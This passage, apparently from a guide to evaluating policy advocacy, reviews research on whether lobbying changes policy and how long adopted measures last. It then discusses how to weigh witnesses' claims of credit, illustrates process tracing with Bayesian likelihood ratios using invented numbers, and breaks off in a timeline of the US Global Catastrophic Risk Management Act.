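*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues before the US federal government for four years each. The team sampled organisations from the reports that lobbyists must file by law, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently. Earlier researchers had tended to study famous fights, which are unlikely to be typical. The issues in this sample ranged from trade relations with China to the rates Medicaid paid clinical social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, then checked what had happened on each issue.

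| What happened to the policy | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy therefore changed on 40 of the 98 issues, and the changes were usually large. Campaigns were slow, with lobbying on 62 issues starting before the first two-year period and continuing after it.

People have read these counts in opposite ways. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Drutman (2010), in *Lobbying Yields Nothing?*, replied that lobbyists had succeeded 40% of the time, "an astonishing success rate" for Washington, and that a longer study might have pushed the figure above half. Both readings treat issues as if they were campaigns. *Lobbying and Policy Change* identified 214 sides across the 98 issues, counting everyone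 who wanted the same result as one side. The most common aim was to keep the existing policy, and lobbyists with that aim won when nothing changed. Where policy did change, some lobbyists had opposed the change, and others had supported a change that would have happened without them. The 40% therefore roughly measures how often policy changes when organised groups care about it, and the share that changed because of those groups could be much smaller.

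Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no sign that the better-funded side wins more often, although one might expect it to if lobbying were decisive. Across individual organisations, no measure of resources had a correlation with success as high as 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they compared sides on the same issue, the side that spent more on lobbying got its way 52% of the time.

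Resources may still matter. Rich organisations often worked alongside poor ones, and a strong push for change tended to bring out strong opponents, so the two sides usually had similar resources. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance. The better-resourced side won five of the twelve where it wanted change, and six of the seven where it wanted to keep the existing policy.

Resources also predicted outcomes better when the team measured them relative to the opposition's. A side seeking change had a 17% predicted chance of getting at least some of it within two years if its relative resources were at the 20th percentile, and a 32% chance if they were at the 80th. After four years the relationship had disappeared. Resources may bring forward changes that would have happened anyway. But the team also pointed out that groups put their money into fights they think they can win, which would produce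 the same pattern even if the money had no influence.

The President's position mattered more. With other factors held at typical values, challengers had a 24% chance of some change within two years if the administration was not defending the existing policy, and 6% if it was. Significant change followed within four years in eight of the twelve cases where the administration itself pushed for change. Estimates for high-level allies in general are less stable. The side with more of them won 45% of the time in the manuscript that the team submitted in 2008, but 78% of the time in the printed book.

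Baumgartner's results differ from those of the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) attributes part of the disagreement to how each team measured influence. None of this work can show what any one group changed, because nobody assigned the lobbying at random.

### Experiments on legislators

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures and randomly assigned which legislators received the lobbyists' research on which bills.

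In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed members of a southern state's lower house in their offices. The experiment covered 81 legislators and 16 bills, and he briefed each legislator assigned to him on four of the bills. A member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to other legislators. The researchers then counted who cosponsored each bill, a public sign of support. Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills in the comparison group, 13.5% of those the campaigner had briefed them on and 26.7% of those the staffer had briefed them on.

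Much of the staffer's apparent success came from luck, because he was disproportionately assigned two bills that were already popular. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between bills, his estimated effect was 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so anything from a small negative effect to a gain of about 10 points is plausible. Camp and colleagues describe the staffer's information as influential, but their data are also compatible with no effect. The campaigner's estimated effect was −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1, which makes a gain of more than about 3 points unlikely.

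The other three experiments took place in a northern state, with around 200 legislators in each. In the first two, a private college's lobbyist emailed legislators asking them to tweet their support, and included a page of research on education funding in some of the emails. In the first year, 1.4% of those sent the research tweeted, against 2.9% of those sent only the request. A repeat the following year gave 2.4% against 3.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the last experiment, the president of a trade association wrote to half the legislators and did not contact the rest, and nobody in either group tweeted.

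These results count against the idea that sending legislators good information reliably wins their support. They are weaker evidence about advocacy aimed at a few people early on. The bills were already drafted, and in the northern state the researchers left out party leaders because the college's lobbyist could not risk having them assigned at random. An advocate who wants a catastrophic-risk clause in the annual defence act would mostly need the help of a few such people: a sponsor, a committee chair and the staff who write the text.

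Earlier experiments, which Camp and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. Yan found in 2020 that a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to back the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents worked better. In 2022 Grose and colleagues reported that lobbying legislators' staff raised legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 percentage points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner. Zelizer had tested the same veterans' staffer a year before the experiment described above, and found that his briefings made legislators about 60% more likely to support a bill.

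### Experiments with officials who can act

Cosponsoring a bill does not itself change policy, but mayors can often change a policy themselves, which makes them easier to study. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, they told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. This is the clearest evidence that information alone can change what a government does, though the policy was cheap and simple and the mayors stood to gain revenue from it.

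Results from American cities suggest that this doesn't happen everywhere. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, looked at 30 cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to letters and other messages. The cities went on to use the versions they had tested in 27% of cases. Stronger results made little difference to whether a city adopted a change. The most important factor was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent or introduced a new one, and changes to existing messages were much more likely to be adopted. Since cities often don't use their own findings, a think tank cannot assume that a ministry will act on a sound paper. The pattern also suggests that lengthening the horizon of an existing risk assessment is easier than creating a new office, such as a government Chief Risk Officer.

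### How long an adopted measure lasts

The policy-years calculation depended on assumptions about how long a measure would last and whether it would pass later after a defeat. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist at Stanford, studied both questions in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He traced more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. He used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. Whether a proposal gets 50.1% or 49.9% of the vote is nearly random, so later differences between proposals that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed are probably due to the result.

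A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in operation, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed within the first few years or decades, after which the gap closed more slowly. Supporters of defeated proposals try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that municipalities where a land-conservation referendum narrowly failed later held about half a referendum more, on average, than those where one narrowly passed.

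If the gap stays at 40 percentage points or more throughout the century, passing a measure now instead of narrowly losing adds an average of at least 40 years in effect. The invented policy-years example gave only 12.5. Freitas-Groff noted that people who estimate the value of policy campaigns often assume a gain of about five years, which is far too low on his figures. This persistence makes causing a win more valuable, but it isn't evidence that a particular group caused one.

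It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond referendums. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in acts of Congress, but his sample was smaller, and there were hints that a weaker version of a defeated act often passes later. Catastrophic-risk measures can also end without being repealed. Officials can finish the assessment and strategy that the US Act requires while the law remains on the books, and a future British government may replace the UK Framework. On the other hand, Freitas-Groff found that policies with more news coverage before the vote persisted less. This suggests that obscure measures last longer, and most measures on catastrophic risk are obscure.

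### Whether the findings carry over

The argument for applying this research to catastrophic-risk advocacy has four steps:

1. Most proposals to change policy stall, often because nobody in power has time for them.
2. Catastrophic-risk proposals go through the same legislatures and ministries as other proposals.
3. They attract little publicity and few organised opponents, which makes them easier to move.
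4. Their advocates therefore make a difference at least as often as other lobbyists do.

Good evidence supports the claim that most proposals stall. More than 40% of the sides that Baumgartner and colleagues studied complained of a lack of attention or interest before anyone had actively opposed them.

The US Act went through broadly the same institutions as the issues the researchers sampled, which mostly involved Congress, but they sampled those issues more than twenty years ago. The UK Framework is a poorer fit. Ministers had already promised a strategy, so it resembles the issues where the White House was itself pushing for change. None of these studies measured how often advocates get a passage added to a document that a government has already decided to publish.

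The evidence on publicity is mixed. The literature review *Informational Lobbying* puts 65% confidence in the view that lobbying works better on issues the public isn't following, and 70% in the view that money spent opposing a proposal goes further than money spent promoting one. If the view about opposition is right, a proposal without opponents has an advantage. But in Baumgartner's sample, policy changed on 9 of the 29 least prominent issues and on 19 of the 34 in the two most prominent categories. The relationship was not statistically significant, and some issues may have drawn attention because policy was already changing. Still, the sample doesn't support the idea that obscurity helps. A lack of opponents wasn't always enough either. A broad coalition of telephone companies and consumer groups tried and failed to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills.

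Even if catastrophic-risk measures are easier to advance, their advocates do not necessarily make more difference, because a measure that nobody opposes is also more likely to pass without a campaign once officials agree with it. Congress passed a law to reduce needle injuries in hospitals with no votes against it, and with such broad support, any one campaigner may have been unnecessary. Suppose an uncontroversial measure has an 80% chance of passing with a campaign and 75% without. If it passes, there is about a 6% chance that it would have failed without the campaign. For a neglected measure with a 20% chance with a campaign and 10% without, the figure is 50%, although the campaign is much less likely to succeed.

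When a measure has no opponents, the effect advocates can have depends on the reason. If officials already want the measure, advocates can add little beyond speed and detail, but if nobody in government has thought about it, an outside group could be the only reason it comes up. Animal Ask credits lobbying with the creation of a US programme to detect asteroids, which could be either kind of case. The general studies do not separate the two kinds, so an evaluator has to find out which one a case is.

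### What starting probability to use

For a measure that has already passed, the useful starting probability is the chance that the campaign was a but-for cause. As in the invented policy-years example, this is the increase in the chance of success divided by the chance of success with the campaign. Applying the same formula to the studies gives very different answers:

| Comparison | Success without the advantage | Success with it | Share of successes that needed it |
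|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner's briefings (Camp and colleagues) | 16.3% of bills cosponsored | No gain detected | Near zero |
| Staffer's briefings, adjusted (Camp and colleagues) | 16.3% | 20.3% | 20% |
| Same staffer a year earlier (Zelizer) | Not needed for the calculation | 60% higher than without | 38% |
| Low and high relative resources, two years (Baumgartner and colleagues) | 17% | 32% | 47% |

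None of these figures is a direct estimate for a catastrophic-risk law. Three of them concern cosponsorship, and two of those concern a member of the legislature's own staff. The highest is based on a correlation and disappears after four years. Together, the figures can support a starting probability of anywhere from a few per cent to a little under one half that an adopted measure would not have been adopted without the campaign as a whole. It makes sense to keep the bottom of the range above zero, because the experiments did not cover drafting or private talks with leaders, where advocates may do most of their work. The range should be lower for one organisation among several. The chance that an organisation contributed at all is higher, but none of these studies estimates it.

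An evaluator could justify starting above one half if nobody else would have raised the subject, but that depends on the case and would need its own evidence.

The range is wide mainly because researchers can rarely observe the steps between a conversation and a law. The experiments randomised contact with legislators late in the process and measured only whether they publicly supported the bill, while the study that followed issues to their outcomes could not randomise anything. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, note that few studies connect lobbying to the fate of bills, partly because few legislatures publish which groups took a position on which bill. They used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where this information is published. Wider access to such records would improve estimates of how often lobbied bills pass, but it would not help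 researchers estimate how often those bills would have passed without lobbying.

Animal Ask concluded that campaigners should not use the published figures to model the effects of lobbying, and suggested asking experts or panels of skilled forecasters instead. Forecasters can get better at predicting whether a bill will pass because they eventually learn the result. But their judgement of whether a bill that passed would have failed without its advocates is much harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened.

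## How far to trust advocates, officials and rivals as witnesses

Most evidence about an advocacy group's influence comes from people who were involved, including the group itself, its funders and partners, officials, legislators' staff, rival groups and opponents. Each saw only part of the process, and each may gain from making the group's role look larger or smaller.

GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, suggests asking an advocacy group which policy changes it claims full or partial credit for, what it did to achieve them, and who opposes the changes it wants now. A donor can use the answers to find witnesses the group would not have offered as references.

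### Ranking testimony by motive

Founders Pledge's guide to evaluating policy organisations tells its researchers to check a charity's own account against independent referees and written sources. It ranks testimony at four levels, with the most useful first:

1. Well-informed people who have a reason to play down the organisation's role, such as a rival.
2. Well-informed people who have no reason to mislead, such as officials or politicians directly involved in the decision.
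3. Well-informed people who do have a reason to mislead, such as the organisation's campaign partners.
4. People who know less about what the organisation did.

Rivals rank first as witnesses because people seldom give a competitor credit unless they believe it is due. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 groups each campaigned for a measure that passed, and that in 20 cases the measure would not have passed without the group. Partners praise 74 of the groups, including 18 of those 20. Rivals give credit to only 8, including 6 of the 20.

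| Testimony | Groups that receive it | But-for causes among them | Chance that such a group was a but-for cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Praise from a partner | 74 | 18 | 24% |
| Credit from a rival | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| No credit from a rival | 92 | 14 | 15% |

Praise from a partner barely changes the starting probability that a group changed policy, while credit from a rival nearly quadruples it. A rival's refusal to give credit also changes the probability little, because rivals refuse credit to most groups that deserve it.

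The ranking is sound as long as the evaluator has judged the witness's motives and knowledge correctly, and Founders Pledge's examples show how hard that is. A rival is seldom present when officials settle a text, and may know only hearsay from the field. Officials often have reasons to mislead. A partner who attended the drafting meetings may be a better witness than either, if the evaluator asks for evidence that is hard to embellish, such as the date of a meeting or a copy of the draft.

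Agreement among witnesses can also be misleading if they all rely on the same source. The climate advocacy group Clean Air Task Force has a web page titled *effective altruism* that reproduces Founders Pledge's finding that philanthropists, scientists, policy experts and government officials think highly of the group's research. A donor who reads this on both organisations' websites has seen the same evidence twice. The finding is also about the group's reputation, and officials can admire research that never changed a decision.

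### What each witness knows and stands to gain

Most witnesses have motives that pull in both directions:

| Witness | What they can usually know | Why they might overstate the group's part | Why they might understate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | What it sent, to whom and when | Its next grant and its staff's careers | Confidentiality, or legal limits on lobbying |
| Its funder | What the group reported | The funder chose to back it | Fear of appearing to buy policy |
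| Coalition partners | Joint meetings and shared drafts | They share the credit | They compete for the same grants |
| Officials | Internal drafts and colleagues' reasons | Courtesy to a useful adviser | They want credit for the idea |
| Legislators' staff | Who approached the office and whose text it used | Friendship with the advocate | The legislator should appear to lead |
| Rival groups | The public campaign and talk in the field | To warn their own donors of a strong competitor | They want the credit or the money |
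| Opponents | The pressure they faced and the votes they lost | A powerful enemy explains a defeat | To make the group look unimportant |

Even an honest group will tend to overrate its influence. Its staff remember the memos they wrote and the meetings they attended, but they know little about the memos other people sent to the same office. They may believe that they alone pressed for a clause that five organisations had requested.

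American tax law can lead charities to understate their lobbying. A 501(c)(3) charity, whose donors may deduct their gifts, can lose that status if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its activities. Because the law treats nonpartisan research differently from lobbying, a charity has reason to describe a conversation about a bill as a briefing. An evaluator who reads only the charity's public reports may then underestimate what it did.

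Advocates may also conceal their reasons from the people they are trying to influence. One participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation between people who work on AI risk, had heard second-hand of a person whose congressional office took them less seriously after they mentioned existential risk. The participant said the story had not changed their own view much. But if advocates do avoid the subject for this reason, a campaigner might talk to a legislator's aide only about supply chains, and the aide could then honestly tell an evaluator that no catastrophic-risk campaigner had influenced the office.

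Funders depend on what their grantees tell them, and they have a reason to believe it because they have already spent money on the work. The California Endowment, a health foundation, put more into policy and advocacy because it expected broader and more lasting effects than from paying for services alone. It then found these effects difficult to document and commissioned a consultancy to ask evaluation experts how to document them. A foundation in that position has limited means of checking its grantees' accounts.

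Partners often vouch for each other. The Geneva-based Simon Institute for Longterm Governance connects researchers on extreme risks with diplomats and UN officials. In a 2022 review of its first year, it reported that Clarissa Rios Rojas of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had found its help instrumental in designing a workshop series they ran together. In the same review, the institute credited staff at her centre with influencing a major UN report. Both statements may be accurate, but they are not two independent recommendations.

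Officials know most about why a government acted, but they have reasons to flatter the people who lobby them, as 1Day Sooner's founder accepted. An official loses nothing by thanking a think tank for its "invaluable" paper, and the thanks keep free advice coming. The same official, speaking to a minister or a journalist, may present the policy as the department's own idea. An evaluator should therefore find out who the official was talking to, and give more weight to what the official wrote for colleagues before the measure became a success.

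### When opponents describe a group as powerful

When influence becomes an accusation, advocates may have reason to play it down and their rivals to exaggerate it. In 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had paid for people and research on AI policy across the capital. The grant-maker had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government. Fellows were working for several senators, including three who were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation.

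The critics Politico interviewed thought this influence was large and harmful. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, spoke of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. Both wanted Congress to focus on those harms, and it helped their case if the network looked rich and half-hidden.

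The people who would normally want credit for their influence played it down. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals. The Senate offices had their own reasons to play down the fellows' influence. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided his own policy, and Senator Todd Young's said the fellow in his office had only limited involvement in AI.

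The critics' claim that the network was powerful helped their own argument. An evaluator who applied Founders Pledge's ranking mechanically could treat the critics as rivals and mistake this claim for a reluctant admission, the best kind of testimony. The denials are no better as evidence, since everyone who made them would have been embarrassed to say anything else.

Documents from before the dispute are more useful. Open Philanthropy said on a web page that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation". In a document last updated in August 2022, it said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. RAND confirmed the contents of an email in which one of its researchers, Jeff Alstott, said he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI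 with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. RAND said he did so because the proposal was not yet final.

These records are good evidence of access and of an attempt to supply wording, but they do not show that Congress adopted anything as a result. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had put licensing into a legislative framework, but Blumenthal's office would not say whether its Horizon fellow was working on it. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that it reinforced a fear he already had. Politico documented a well-funded network with many points of contact, but not the takeover described in its headline.

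### "Existential risk" in a UN report

In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of international cooperation that the General Assembly had requested the year before. He called for a better definition of the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that humanity faces, and proposed that the UN publish regular reports on global risks. Advocates for reducing these risks had rarely seen their terms used in such an important UN document.

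The Simon Institute wrote that the philosopher Toby Ord and staff from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, "helped introduce" the concepts of existential risk and intergenerational global public goods to the report. It attributed their success to personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office. On the ladder of claims, this is a claim to have supplied wording.

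It counts in the statement's favour that it identifies people, concepts and a route into the UN, each of which an evaluator could check. It is also plausible, since Ord had published *The Precipice*, a well-known book on existential risk, in 2020. But the Simon Institute did not explain how it knew. It worked with the people it was crediting, and it made the statement in an appeal for about $4 million up to 2025, much of it for work on *Our Common Agenda*. Donors would find that work more attractive if people like the institute's partners had already shaped the report. The institute called its estimates of what would have happened without it "at best, educated guesses", but it attached no such caution to its statement about Ord.

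Many other people could have influenced the report. Guterres's office consulted member states, prominent thinkers, young people, civil society and the UN's own agencies. Covid-19 had just shown what a global disaster looks like, and Guterres cited both the pandemic and climate change as reasons to act. The UN had also used some of the report's vocabulary before. Guterres had called climate change a "direct existential threat" in 2018, and the UN Development Programme had published a book on global public goods in 1999. The word "existential" alone is therefore weak evidence of Ord's influence. The report's use of it as a general term for several different dangers is somewhat better evidence, because researchers such as Ord use it that way.

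As with the UK's defence AI strategy, successive drafts would settle most of this by showing whether the passage on existential risks appeared before or after the office heard from Ord. If it appeared before, he may still have encouraged the drafters to keep it. Without drafts, an evaluator could look for emails or meeting notes from 2021 and search other organisations' submissions for the same concepts. The person who wrote the passage would be an especially good witness if the evaluator asked where it came from before mentioning any names. None of this evidence would show how the wording affected what the UN did afterwards, or whether another adviser would have suggested it.

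### Two accounts of why politicians took up AI risk

Insiders can disagree about causes even when none of them is trying to mislead. Politicians in Washington became much more interested in extreme risks from AI during 2023. One communications specialist asked people there why, and reported that they "overwhelmingly" cited a public letter on extinction risk organised that May by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The specialist had also heard that a *Financial Times* article by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, may have had a similar effect in Britain.

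An Open Philanthropy staff member who worked on AI grants credited most of the concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. The staff member considered public argument a small part of what was needed. The examples of progress included export controls on computer chips, a network of government institutes that study AI safety, and a draft code of practice for the European Union's AI law.

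The two accounts conflict only partly, because the communications specialist was explaining political interest and the grant-maker was explaining particular measures. A letter could have put the subject on the agenda while specialists supplied the measures. The grant-maker allowed that public argument might be necessary, and that earlier public writing had influenced many of the people who worked out of public view. A donor deciding which kind of work to fund next would still get conflicting advice from the two witnesses.

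Each witness gave the larger role to the kind of work they knew best. They may have done so honestly, because people in communications see which articles get passed around and grant-makers in policy see years of meetings. Open Philanthropy also had a stake in both accounts because, according to Politico, it had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million before the letter came out.

The people the communications specialist asked in Washington may also have been biased. One famous letter is easier to remember than a series of briefings, and officials may prefer to say that eminent scientists, rather than a lobbyist, changed their minds. Alstott's email helps a little to check the dates. He wrote it on 19 April, so some congressional staff had received a detailed licensing proposal before the letter appeared, though they may not have read it. Neither account mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI had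 released the previous November and which gave politicians a reason to think about AI even without advocacy.

An evaluator could learn more by asking staff about events than about causes. The questions could cover when staff first wrote a memo on extreme AI risks, who had contacted them before that, and what they did differently in the weeks after the letter. The evaluator could then check their answers against calendars and hearing schedules.

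### Wins get announced

Advocates choose which statements to publish, so their record as a whole could mislead even if every statement in it were true. Suppose a group works on ten bills, each with a 10% chance of passing whatever the group does. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Among twenty such groups, about thirteen would have a new law to announce, even though none of them had any effect.

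Funders can encourage this selection without meaning to. In *Learning about impact*, an open letter to grantees, the Hewlett Foundation's policy team asked for a handful of examples that had the highest impact or taught the grantees most. The team encouraged candour and also wanted to hear about outside events and other people's actions. These are sensible questions, but a grantee can answer them honestly and still leave out most of the campaigns that achieved nothing.

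The same problem affects advice on how to influence policy. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes drew lessons from six cases at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk that they described as successful. They advise keeping a database of parliamentarians and sending them messages that suit their interests, among other things. This advice may be good, but without unsuccessful cases for comparison, readers cannot tell whether researchers who failed did the same things.

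The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group separate from the Center for AI Safety, spent two years trying to persuade Congress to license advanced AI systems, then closed for lack of money. One of its former staff published a rare account of the effort. In it, the former employee's most direct answer on whether the work had any impact was "we don't really know".

The account lists more than 406 meetings with congressional staff, eight briefings that reached over 150 of them, and three draft bills in which legislators' offices accepted the group's edits. The edits are the best evidence of influence, because someone could compare the drafts. Some of them expanded the powers of a safety office and protected the financial independence of safety officials. A letter from Congressman Tom Kean Jr. to the heads of AI companies is weaker evidence. It "echoed phrasing" from a survey that the group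 had sent to candidates. The group had also endorsed him, but he may have taken the phrasing from elsewhere.

The author admitted that the group had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and disagreed internally about strategy, and that two founding members had left early. At first, the author put more of the blame for the closure on funders' reluctance to support advocacy. Several people who knew the funding world replied that the group's own shortcomings were the main cause, and the author moved towards their view. Their comments show that it can be useful to consult people with no stake in a group's reputation.

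Even so, this is testimony from an interested party. The author wanted donors to give more to advocacy and hoped that someone would found a successor. The author reported that nobody consulted for the article had argued that the group did more harm than good, but people who agree to help a former employee write about a group that has just closed are likely to judge it kindly. Most groups that fail leave less of a record than this, because staff find new jobs and nobody has a reason to write a final report.

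### Making claims easier to check

A group can make it harder for itself to report only its successes by publishing its goals before the government decides. The Center for AI Policy drafted an action plan each year. Its 2025 plan concentrated on whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and planning by the developers of the most advanced AI systems, and an outsider could compare that list with what Congress later passed. This works only if the goals are few and precise, because a group that lists forty goals will achieve some by luck, and a goal like "raise awareness" is almost impossible to miss. A group can also list a measure that its contacts have said is already coming, so an evaluator still has to find out what caused each success.

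One person who has worked in policy recommends giving proposals, bills and organisations distinctive names so that their authors can recognise them later. If a ministry sets up an office under a name that a think tank invented, the think tank almost certainly contributed something. A name is less useful as evidence if officials change it, as they may well do to make a proposal their own. They can also adopt the name without the substance. A memorable name could be a disadvantage for advocates who believe that open association with catastrophic risk would harm their cause.

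Outside interviewers can improve testimony by choosing the witnesses themselves. They could start from the list of staff who handled a bill, ask how a clause got into it, and bring up the advocacy group only at the end. They should also speak to at least one person who wanted a different result. But they often need the advocates' help to reach anyone, as the MacArthur Foundation's evaluators did. Interviewers also cannot recover what people have forgotten, and officials who now support a policy may remember supporting it earlier than they did.

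The most formal system for checking such claims is probably the UK's Research Excellence Framework, a periodic assessment of university research that helps determine how much public money each university receives. Since 2014 universities have had to submit case studies of their research's effects outside academia, and in 2021 these counted for a quarter of the overall result. Each case study lists sources that could corroborate the effects, such as official documents or letters from people who used the research. The research must have made a distinct and material contribution, so universities have to claim that the effect would have been smaller or would not have happened without it. Few advocacy groups make a claim about what would have happened without them.

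The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk submitted a case study to the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) in 2021, and Rios Rojas and colleagues reproduce its summary. The centre credited its "research and lobbying activity" with leading governments and AI businesses worldwide to pay more attention to existential risk and introduce measures against it. The REF rewards influence on policy, so the centre had a reason to claim lobbying that an American charity would have reason to avoid mentioning. The centre also said it had created an all-party parliamentary group for future generations, inspired a campaign for a future generations bill, and changed international norms on publishing AI research and assessing risks.

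Some of these claims are easier to corroborate than others. An all-party parliamentary group is an informal association of members from several parties, and its founding members can say who organised it. The leaders of the campaign for the bill can say what inspired them, though a campaign may not produce a law. No single witness could confirm that the centre changed an international norm or the attention of governments everywhere, because many organisations were trying to do the same.

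The REF also leaves the selection problem largely in place. Each university chooses which case studies to submit, so assessors see its best stories and few of its failures. The REF's definition of impact covers "any effect on" public policy, so a modest influence on a consultation can qualify alongside a new law. Guidance from Cambridge suggests using citations in government reports as evidence, but officials sometimes cite research to support a decision they have already made. The university also chooses whom to ask for letters, and it has no reason to submit one from an official who remembers events differently, so the assessors will probably never learn of the disagreement.

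## Process tracing, applied to the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Process tracing means testing a causal account of one case by working out what evidence should exist if that account or a rival were true, then looking for it. Suppose a think tank says its lobbying got a clause into a law, and a sceptic says the sponsor had already planned the clause. If the think tank is right, the sponsor's early drafts should lack the clause, and someone in the office may remember where it came from. The clause may appear in a draft from before their first meeting if the sceptic is right. The method suits advocacy because it doesn't need a comparable case without lobbying, and because it can combine testimony from witnesses who all have something to gain.

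In *Process-Tracing Methods* (2013), Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen ask researchers to describe every step between cause and outcome, including who did what at each one. For example, a lobbyist contacts a senator's office, the staff take up the idea, a drafter writes the text, the senator introduces it, and party leaders allow it into a bill that is going to pass. Lobbying can take place and a law can pass without such a chain connecting them.

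### Four kinds of test

Traces range from those that can settle a question to those that barely affect it. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera sorted them by how likely an investigator would be to find the trace if the claim were true, and how hard the trace would be to explain if the claim were false. David Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) illustrated the four resulting tests with a Sherlock Holmes story.

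A straw-in-the-wind test uses a trace that fits the claim slightly better than it fits rival explanations. For example, a senator might give a speech that repeats a phrase a think tank often uses, but the senator could have picked up the phrase elsewhere.

A hoop test checks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the claim were true. Here, the think tank must have reached the office, directly or through someone else, before the text was final. If it did not, the claim is very likely false. Passing the test proves little, because many groups reach many offices.

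A smoking-gun test uses evidence that would be hard to explain unless the claim were true, such as an email in which a staff member thanks the think tank for a clause and says it went into the bill unchanged. Most staff never write such emails, so not finding one is only weak evidence against the claim.

A doubly decisive test can confirm one explanation and eliminate the other. A complete file of dated drafts showing who submitted each change would provide such a test for a claim about wording, but governments rarely release these files.

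The following invented probabilities show how the tests differ:

| Test | Chance of finding the trace if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 5% | 4 | 0.84 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favors neither explanation. The smoking gun in the table is fairly weak, and an email as explicit as the one above might justify a ratio of 20 or more.

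### Updating a probability

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change that each piece of evidence should make:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds describe belief before the evidence, and posterior odds describe belief after it. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25 (20 divided by 80).

Suppose, still with invented numbers, that an evaluator starts with a 20% chance that a campaign was a but-for cause of a law. The campaign passes the hoop test, which multiplies the odds by 1.9 and raises the probability to 32%. The evaluator then finds the smoking gun, with its ratio of 4. The odds are now

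0.25 × 1.9 × 4 = 1.9

which is a probability of about 66%. Had the campaign failed the hoop test instead, the probability would have dropped to about 2%. Had the evaluator looked for the smoking gun alone and found nothing, it would have slipped from 20% to 17%.

Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the two items are independent once we assume that a given explanation is true. Suppose the smoking gun is a staff member's email, and the group's funder then retells the story in a newsletter. An evaluator who treats the newsletter as new evidence with a ratio of 4 will calculate odds of 7.6 and a probability of 88%. But the newsletter only repeats the email, so its ratio should be 1 and the probability should stay at 66%. In practice, dependence is usually partial. For example, two staff members may each remember a meeting but have also talked about it since, so the evaluator has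 to judge how much the second memory adds to the first.

### How the Act became law

ProPublica's *S.4488* lists the formal steps for the Senate bill, which Portman introduced with Peters. The two men led the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Peters as chairman and Portman as its senior Republican, and their own committee handled the bill. The main events of 2022 were these:

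| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 June | Portman and Peters introduce the bill, numbered S.4488 |
| 13 July | Senators John Cornyn and Alex Padilla introduce a related bill on emergency readiness |
| 28 July | Representatives Michael McCaul and Dina Titus introduce the House companion, H.R.8574 |
| 3 August | The Senate committee approves an amended version |
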